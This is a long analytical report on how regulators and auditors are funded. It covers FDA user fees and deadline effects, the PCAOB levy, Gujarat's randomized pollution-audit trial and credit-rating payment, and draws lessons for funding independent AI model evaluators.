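In March 2013 an automatic cut to federal spending, known as the sequester, also applied to the fees. It blocked the FDA from using over $80 million in fees across its various programmes until Congress released the money in early 2014. Companies had paid these fees, so withholding them saved taxpayers nothing. Reviews of new drugs mostly stayed on schedule, but the episode exposed a weakness in the design, because Congress has to let the FDA spend the fees each year and can therefore hold them back.

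Government shutdowns can also interrupt fee funding, because the FDA can collect a new year's fees only after Congress has passed a spending law, even a temporary one, that covers the agency. During the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, the FDA used its reserve to continue reviewing applications that companies had already paid for, but it could not accept new ones that required a fee. It also suspended many routine food inspections, which had no comparable funding. In January 2019 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, warned that the funds for drug review would last only a few more weeks.

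The same division of work applied in the 43-day shutdown of autumn 2025, which was shorter than the ten weeks the reserve is meant to cover. Reviews already under way continued, and in late October the FDA approved Lynkuet, a Bayer drug for hot flushes. Companies with new applications had to wait, but their delay doesn't appear in the FDA's record of missed deadlines because the review period starts only once a company can submit.

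The reserve helped less with the layoffs of 2025. That spring the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, and promised to spare drug reviewers and inspectors. But reviewers depend on colleagues who schedule meetings, manage documents and write policy. The FDA missed its June deadline for a KalVista Pharmaceuticals drug for a rare swelling disorder. According to the company, the agency cited a heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug in early July. Other reviews also ran late, though there is no sign that the FDA stopped meeting its deadlines overall.

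These layoffs happened while fee income was rising, so a shortage of company money can't explain them. Fees can pay a reviewer's salary, but they can't stop a health secretary from dismissing the reviewer, and they don't keep leaders in place. BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* reports that the FDA had reversed earlier advice to developers of rare-disease drugs. Some of its recommendations changed again after the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of its biologics centre left in spring 2026. A company can spend years on a trial that follows the old advice.

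The American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* calls recent turnover and limited resources a possible "central execution risk" for the next agreement. The proposed terms would require the FDA to publish hiring data and report on restaffing the review programme, which would make a staff shortage easier to spot but wouldn't prevent one.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The most serious objection to the fees concerns the deadlines the FDA agrees to in return. The FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and on 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that could be a major improvement, within six. For entirely new drugs, this period now starts two months after submission. The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug. But Congress considers how well the agency meets its deadlines when it renews the fees, and a reviewer who still has doubts in the ninth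 month may feel pressure to settle them quickly.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, looked for signs of this in drugs approved after the fees began. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They then counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. After the FDA found mistakes in their data, they published new figures in July 2008, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports:

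| Version | Drugs approved near a deadline | Later had severe safety problems | Other drugs | Later had severe safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 (approvals 1993–2004) | 97 | 14% | 216 | 3% |
| July 2008 (approvals 1993–2005) | 88 | 15% | 226 | 5% |

In the first version, drugs approved near a deadline were about four and a half times as likely to have severe problems. The corrections reduced that to about three times. That gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the percentages imply only about 13 drugs with problems in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on getting each drug's record right.

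Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, and said the FDA's records had also missed "a whole bunch". Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug evaluation, had answered the first version by saying that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and that the deadlines were only guidelines. The FDA also disclosed that, earlier that year, its head of new drug reviews had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary. If managers needed permission, they had presumably treated the deadlines as more than guidelines.

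A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by examining the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a not-yet-approved drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. For standard drugs, the chance peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened the deadline to ten months in 1997.

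The moving peak is strong evidence that deadlines change when the FDA makes decisions, but the study's evidence on safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, approval in the two months before a deadline was associated with 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers adjusted for the disease a drug treats, its novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They suggest, based on records from the FDA's advisory committees, that the link arises because reviewers rush the final work on warning labels and risk-management plans.

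An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline and more of them later cause harm. To test this, the researchers also compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and found a similar pattern. This makes the alternative less likely, but drugs and the monitoring of side effects also changed between the two periods.

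In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the whole result, arguing that the 2012 study left out obvious confounding factors (other differences between the drugs that could explain the gap) and contained clear data errors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's reputation was at stake, as was Carpenter's. There are so few withdrawals to count that reasonable choices about the data can change whether the link is significant.

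Newer evidence avoids the dispute over the FDA's own review deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even without formal targets at those times. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved during these periods were also linked with more adverse effects.

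These studies make it more plausible that hurried decisions are worse, but they also weaken the case against company fees as such, because a regulator funded entirely by taxpayers can still rush before a holiday, and a fee-funded one could work without strict deadlines. Carpenter suggested relying less on deadlines and paying for many more full-time staff. The studies also don't settle whether the deadlines do more harm than good, because patients benefit from getting effective drugs months earlier.

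### Whether fees make the FDA defer to industry

Individual companies have little power over the FDA through their fees, because they can't take their applications to a friendlier reviewer or negotiate their own price. Steven Grossman, a policy consultant, told BioSpace that the money pays for timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes". An AI evaluator with half a dozen possible clients is much more vulnerable to pressure from any one of them.

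The industry has more influence as a group because it helps negotiate the goals. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, an article calling for structural reform of the FDA, links the fee agreements to a more cooperative relationship between the agency and the companies. It notes that industry praised the priorities in the most recent commitment letter, including new kinds of meetings with FDA staff. Consumer groups take part through separate consultations. At one in April 2026, they raised concerns about transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA's meeting summary (2026).

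The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA eventually approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, according to the review for emergency physicians. This could be because the FDA became more lenient or because companies submitted better applications after more meetings with its staff, and the figures don't show which.

### What the 2027 renewal puts at risk

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on 30 September 2027, along with its authority to charge for reviews of generic drugs, medical devices and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs). The agency published its proposed commitment letter in August 2026. It must send Congress its final recommendations by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

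If Congress missed the deadline, a ten-week reserve would last until early December 2027. Managers would have to prepare for layoffs well before then, and experienced reviewers might leave as soon as a lapse looked likely. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, the president did not sign the last renewal until 30 September 2022, the final day of the previous authority.

A long lapse is unlikely because so many people would lose from it. Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) says Congress and everyone else involved treat the renewal as a "must pass" bill. Members therefore use it to pursue other changes to drug regulation, which can slow the negotiations. The law firm thinks Congress may debate faster approval routes, incentives for rare-disease drugs and the regulation of medical AI.

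The terms of the renewal could matter more than a lapse. The proposal keeps the main review deadlines, as RAPS reports in *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter*, so the dispute over rushed approvals will continue. But the proposal would let the FDA extend a deadline once if a company responds to problems found in a factory inspection, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). That would give reviewers an alternative to a hurried approval or a refusal. The proposal would also change how the FDA sets its fees, which could cause a one-time fall in revenue, according to Gingery's *PDUFA VIII* (2026).

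### What depends on the ban on unapproved drugs

Application fees work because a company can't sell its drug without a review. If AI developers could release a model without an evaluation, many wouldn't pay $4.6 million and wait ten months for one. Others would pay only an evaluator they expected to be lenient.

The ban also creates political support for the funding. The Chamber of Commerce is urging Congress to renew the fees early because slow reviews would delay its members' products. AI developers that can release a model without a test don't have that reason to lobby for more testers. The FDA's review deadlines also depend on the ban, because companies accepted the fees in exchange for a shorter wait for approval.

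The reserve, the public-funding floor and the practice of setting the total before dividing it would work without a ban on selling unapproved products. An AI testing body could use all three if a law required developers to pay whether or not they submitted a model for testing. The yearly fee on drugs already on the market is similar, because the companies that pay it already have the approval they need. But the penalty for not paying still depends on the ban, because the FDA's refusal to accept new applications from a company that owes fees matters only if the company needs approval to sell its next drug.

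## Financial audit and the levy that funds its regulator

A company that lists its shares in the United States must publish audited accounts, so, like a drug maker, it can't avoid an outside review. But the listed company hires and pays its own auditor, whereas a drug maker must take its application to the FDA. Listed companies and stockbrokers also pay a levy that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects audit firms. A formula sets each company's share of the levy, so the company can't negotiate it the way it can negotiate its auditor's fee.

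### Enron and the law of 2002

Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so refusing to approve the accounts would have put both sums at risk. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators looked into the company. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

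A second scandal at another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, pushed Congress to act. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 "almost unanimously", as board member Kara Stein recalled at a PCAOB meeting in December 2025.

Companies still pay their auditors under the Act, but the job of hiring the auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work has moved from executives to an audit committee of directors who are independent of management. The auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits. The partner who leads the audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, although the firm can keep the client indefinitely. The Act also created the PCAOB and the levy that funds it.

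The consulting ban would have removed much of the $27 million that Andersen stood to lose. But the Act doesn't set a minimum audit fee, so an audit committee can still press for a discount.

### When companies push down audit fees

The recession of 2008 gave many companies a reason to ask their auditors for a fee cut. Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li (2014), in *Fee pressure and audit quality*, estimated the normal audit fee for each company and subtracted what it paid. If the normal fee was $1 million and the company paid $850,000, the fee pressure was $150,000. They then checked for misstatements in the accounts that the auditor had approved. In 2008, greater fee pressure was associated with more misstatements, and the link was statistically significant. According to Compliance Week, a trade publication, the sample included nearly 2,000 companies, almost half of which got a fee cut that year.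 It says the findings are a particular concern for smaller audit firms.

The study doesn't prove that low fees caused the errors. A company whose sales collapsed in 2008 had reason both to seek a lower audit fee and to make its finances look better than they were.

Later research makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to the recession. *How Do Audit Firms Respond to Fee Pressure*, by Erik Beardsley of the University of Notre Dame and his co-authors, examined 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013, according to Compliance Week. It found that offices under fee pressure shifted towards selling other services, especially small and mid-sized offices and those outside the four largest firms. Growth in other services was associated with more misstatements, but only where audit fees were also under pressure. This suggests that consulting does most harm when the audit no longer pays well.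 Both studies can count only errors that were discovered, so they may miss the worst audits, where nobody noticed the mistake.

Research on companies that pay more than the expected fee is less consistent. A higher fee can buy more hours of checking, but it can also make the auditor more anxious to keep the client. Moon (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For*, calls the evidence mixed and cites a 2013 study by Lobo and Zhao in which companies that paid a premium had fewer restatements (corrections to published accounts), once the researchers adjusted for each company's risk. That result fits the research on fee pressure.

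AI evaluators could face the same difficulty, because even a flat fee can be too small to pay for a thorough test.

### The case for letting companies pay

Defenders of the system argue that an auditor who returns every year learns how the business makes money and which estimates its managers tend to stretch. That is a good reason to keep the same auditor for several years, but it doesn't require the company to pay, because a public body could hire the same firm for just as long.

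Liability and reputation are better arguments. Investors can sue an auditor that approves false accounts, and Moon cites research showing that a client's reporting failures can damage the auditor's reputation. Andersen's collapse shows that the punishment can be severe, but also that the threat of it can fail, since Andersen had as much to lose as any firm. The partners who worked for Enron would have felt the loss of a $52 million client immediately, while a scandal might never have happened.

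The PCAOB's most serious inspection finding is that a firm did not gather enough evidence to support its audit opinion. Inspectors made this finding in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, and their clients make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

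Inspectors find that a quarter of the Big Four audits they examine lack sufficient evidence, which suggests that fear of lawsuits and scandal is not enough to ensure careful work. The share may be lower across all audits, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. A company's accounts may also be correct even if its auditor did too little checking.

The results are much weaker evidence against company payment in particular, because rushed or poorly trained auditors would make the same mistakes whoever paid them. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers have to change who pays and who chooses the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did this by assigning auditors at random.

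### From budget to invoice

The PCAOB's budget doesn't depend on how any one audit turns out. The audit firms it inspects pay registration and annual fees, and the levy covers most of the rest, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*.

Setting the total takes most of a year and needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the latest round. The PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its plans in March 2025, received general guidance and then submitted a preliminary budget. The government shutdown delayed the SEC's reply, a "passback" letter, until 26 November. The board adopted its budget on 19 December and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026, three weeks into the year it covers. By law, the levy can't exceed the expenses the PCAOB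 is allowed to recover.

The formula in the U.S. Code then divides the companies' part of the levy by market value:

Company's share = companies' total × (its average market value ÷ the combined average market value of all paying companies)

The levy is based on average values over the 12 months before the budget year. According to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies worth $75 million or less generally pay nothing. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and only a tenth of a fund's value counts toward its share. Brokers pay a separate, smaller part of the levy.

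The companies owe a total of $280.3 million for 2026. If they are together worth $67 trillion, Stein's figure for the US stock market, a company worth $67 billion owes about $280,000 and a company worth $100 million owes about $420. When the PCAOB sent its first bills, just under two thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less and the 1,000 largest owed 87% of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

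A company has 30 days to pay the levy, after which it owes interest at 6% a year. With a few exceptions, its auditor can't sign a clean opinion on its accounts until the company has paid both. A listed company needs that opinion, so it has a much stronger reason to pay on time than a government that owes money to the nuclear inspectors and keeps its vote for two years. This is one reason the model appeals to people who want a similar body for AI.

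Federal budget rules affect the PCAOB's funding even though none of it comes from taxpayers. The automatic spending cuts that once blocked some of the FDA's fees also apply to the PCAOB, which must hold back $20.6 million in 2026. That money becomes available again a year later, so the rule mainly delays spending.

### What the SEC controls

The levy protects the PCAOB from companies that would prefer not to pay, but the SEC controls the board's budget and membership. In October 2025 the board proposed cutting its members' pay by 20%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). After a letter from the SEC, it adopted a budget that cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%.

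The table combines figures from the SEC release on the 2025 budget, the SEC (2026) release on the 2026 budget, and the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The pay figures come from Soyoung Ho's *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7m | $362.1m |
| Total levy | $374.9m | $306.0m |
| Levy on companies | $346.1m | $280.3m |
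| Levy on brokers | $28.8m | $25.7m |
| Staff at end of year | 864 | 817 (planned) |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | About $323,000 |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | About $317,000 |

The levy fell by 18.4%, almost twice as much as the budget did. The most likely reason is that the PCAOB had money left over from 2025, when it expected to spend about 6% less than planned. George Botic, then the acting chair, said the new budget would still pay for every inspection the law requires.

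Board members disagreed about whether the cut was too small. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, Christina Ho, an outgoing member, pointed out that the budget had risen by about 40% between 2022 and 2025 and that the PCAOB had underspent by more than 7% a year on average since 2018. She also argued that if more audit deficiencies had justified a larger staff, fewer should justify a smaller one. Stein worried about keeping skilled people and warned that the cut's effects might not be clear for several years. Ho's figures are good evidence that the PCAOB could absorb this cut, but shrinking a regulator whenever it finds fewer deficiencies gives it a financial reason to keep finding them.

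The levy may have limited staff losses at the PCAOB. The PCAOB planned to reduce its staff by 5% in 2026, while the SEC, whose spending Congress sets each year, had lost 15% of its staff since early 2025, according to Soyoung Ho. This is only one comparison, and funding may not explain the difference, because the SEC's leaders wanted a smaller agency.

Congress came close to removing the levy in 2025. A Republican proposal would have stopped using it to fund the PCAOB, sent the fees to the Treasury and moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair 'Deeply Troubled' By GOP's Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*. The House passed it as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate took it out.

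In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three new members, leaving only Botic from the old board (SEC, 2026). The chair, Demetrios Logothetis, retired in 2019 after 40 years at EY, one of the firms the PCAOB inspects. His term runs until October 2030, but a change of president could end it sooner. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, noted in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary Cuts* that there were similar clear-outs under Biden and in Trump's first term.

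### Fewer faults at the largest firms

The new chair also wants to change how inspections work. Stein said the PCAOB usually reviews more than 900 audits a year, with a staff of over 500 inspectors. Logothetis plans to focus on each firm's quality-control system and to review individual audits mainly to confirm that the system works, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. On 2 November 2026, the SEC approved changes to the quality-control rules that the plan depends on, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

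The argument for this is sensible, because a flaw in a firm's system can affect every audit it does. But a system can look sound on paper while individual teams cut corners. Logothetis said the PCAOB might inspect more audits under the new approach, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the PCAOB was considering deep cuts to its inspection staff, in an article excerpted in Going Concern's *Friday Footnotes* (2026). If the PCAOB did both, inspectors would have less time for each audit, much as the Pentagon's remaining testers have less time for each weapon.

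Inspectors are already finding far fewer serious deficiencies at the Big Four. The earliest figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*:

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, questions the latest figure in his article for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year. Inspectors examined about 64 audits at each firm. Kramer puts the chance of a random fall this large across the Big Four at 1 in 14,000, which he calculated with an AI model and then checked. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided inspectors chose audits the same way in both years.

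Firms can challenge a draft report in private before the PCAOB publishes it. The four reports on the 2024 inspections all carried the same date, but those on the 2025 inspections were dated from 21 May to 22 July 2026, with EY's the last. Kramer suspects that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to drop some findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

Two facts weaken his suspicion. The rate was only 12% in 2020, so 8% is less extraordinary than it looks beside the 2022 and 2023 rates. Botic had also reported improvement in the preliminary 2025 results before the new chair took office. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's own body, credits firms with fixing problems found in earlier inspections. But later changes could still have made the improvement look larger.

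Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would settle the question. The law keeps the drafts confidential, but a company's audit committee can ask its auditor what changed, and Kramer thinks Congress could demand the same information.

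## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

Inspectors can count poor financial audits, but it is hard to show how many of them result from companies paying their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's regulator changed that arrangement for about half of the factories in a trial and kept it for the rest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the system changed much more than who paid the auditors.

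### Readings just below the limit

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because ordinary inspections were failing to control pollution. Heavily polluting factories had to hire a certified private firm to audit them. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

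Under the rules, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify firms that filed false reports. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Factories that disclosed a payment paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

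The researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at factories under the old system. The clearest results are for dust from boiler chimneys, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, including 73% that were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The repeat measurements found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

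The repeat measurements did not cluster just below the limit the way the auditors' readings did. They would have if factories had been cleaning up only as much as the law required. The repeat measurements also showed more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a safe number was cheaper than measuring.

### Design of the trial

The trial covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new system, which had four parts:

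- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor. These colleges could not compete for audits of the factories in the trial.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

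The main comparison comes from the last season of the second year, the only time the researchers had repeat readings from both groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between audit and repeat readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
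| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. The new system cut the average gap by about 70%, though auditors still reported too many dust readings just below the limit.

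Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the results changed only because the trial attracted more honest firms. The evidence is weaker for the gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat readings. When the comparison is made within the same firms, the estimated improvement in that gap falls from 0.21 to 0.15 standard deviations and could be due to chance.

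The new system did not get more factories audited. Each year between a quarter and just over a third of the factories in each group filed no report, even though the board could close them for it.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it falls by almost half if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The researchers argue against capping them because the factories with those readings had long records of violations.

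*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, describes a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants. In the paper, nearly all of the improvement is in water pollution, and the change in air pollution is too small to distinguish from zero.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The board ordered or threatened closure, or cut off the power, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

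### Why a pool might not be enough

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. It also can't separate the effect of changing who paid the auditors from the effect of paying them more, since the new fee was nearly twice the old average.

Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the start, before the researchers linked pay to accuracy. Their readings then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy payments began. This suggests that the payments helped, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. There is tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped too. Auditors whose work had recently been checked at an old-system factory became more accurate at other old-system factories, presumably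 because they expected more checks.

If the board had only paid auditors from a pool, an auditor would have received 45,000 rupees whether or not it measured anything. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than the old shortcuts. An auditor could have kept that money by inventing a figure just below the limit, and the factory might have paid extra for it. Random assignment would have stopped the factory from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but the factory could still have bribed the one it got.

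Repeat measurements make inventing results much riskier. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a check, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has an 11% chance of avoiding every check (0.8¹⁰). The accuracy payments alone would not have been enough for the average auditor, because the highest and lowest rates differed by only 17,500 rupees. Auditors probably also feared losing their certification or their place in the scheme.

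If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, factories could still reward lenient ones by hiring them again. The parts of the package support each other, so copying only the pool could lose much more than a quarter of the benefit.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but any change needed the High Court's agreement, which came only in 2015. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines required auditors to be randomly assigned and their work to be double-checked.

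The double-checking did not happen as planned. In 2019, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which supported the trial. None of the officials explained why, but 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Random assignment was easier to keep because software does it, and the board still planned to use it for the 2020–21 audits, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

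A shortage of staff is a plausible explanation. In February 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, or 31%, according to CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor. The chapter also reviews audits of 26 industrial sites and finds that some air readings did not match those from the board's own inspections or from continuous monitors. The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not check them. The mismatches don't prove that false reporting has returned, because readings from different days can honestly differ and the sites included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the factories in the trial. Repeat visits within a couple of weeks would have helped to settle the question.

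Another state, Odisha, officially ordered pooled payment. Factories would pay the state's pollution board a yearly fee, and the board would choose auditors at random and pay them (OSPCB 2017). The fee for larger factories was 25,000 rupees, well below the cost of a proper audit in Gujarat, although the Odisha audits may have required less work. 3ie found that Odisha had not put the change into practice by 2019.

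India's national Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 also require random assignment, according to TaxTMI. The rules leave the fees and the method of assignment to later guidelines, according to Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules, 2025*.

### A rating agency that changed who paid

A change at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for S&P's ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch in 1970.

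*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's provides a benchmark because both agencies should have raised their ratings if the economy improved and bonds became safer. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, and afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, either because the issuer probably paid a higher fee or because the bond's credit quality was lower.

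The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), a summary with the same title, estimates that the increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

This is good evidence that payment affects judgement even when nobody fabricates a measurement. It is weaker than a randomised trial, because only one agency switched and it may have changed its methods at the same time. The comparison also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P could have been too harsh before 1974.

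The users of a rating aren't necessarily neutral payers either. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) finds that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make poorly rated ones expensive to hold. A pool that funds AI audits could have a similar problem if its managers wanted models to pass.

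### How far the results apply to AI audits

*Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper on AI auditing, cites the Gujarat trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them. But the trial tested the pool together with other changes, and the paper credits the pool with their combined effect. A proposed fund for AI assessments would need those other changes too, and some of them are harder to reproduce than the pool.

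Random assignment requires several auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. AI has only a few specialised evaluators. If only one can properly test a model for biological weapons risks, a random draw among qualified evaluators will always pick that one. A public body could still appoint that evaluator and stop the developer from dismissing it, which would preserve part of the benefit of random assignment. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) argues that public appointment should reduce conflicts of interest but could cause delays, and that private auditors might get less access than a public authority would.

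Appointment also doesn't remove other business ties. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether PwC or EY would hesitate to criticise Meta's or Google's recommendation systems if they also audited the company's accounts. Because there are so few experts in AI, the people who check an auditor's work may be its competitors or former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit.

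Repeat checks would work for some AI tests. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluation on the same version of the model, if the developer kept that version available. For Epoch's Erdős benchmark, this would cost about $4,000. But no measurement comparable to a dust reading can show whether a company's safeguards are adequate. When specialists for the Commerce Department's Inspector General scored software flaws, their ratings matched in only 12% of cases. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a checker when ratings vary this much, they would have a reason to guess what the checker was likely to say.

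Italy offers some evidence that random assignment can help without such readings. A 2011 reform replaced mayors' choice of the auditors who oversee town budgets with a random draw. Towns switched as their auditors' terms ended between 2012 and 2015, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not yet done so. Net budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. These results show that the new auditors affected the towns' finances, but they don't directly show that the auditors' reports were more accurate. In 2019 large towns regained the power to choose the head of their audit committee.

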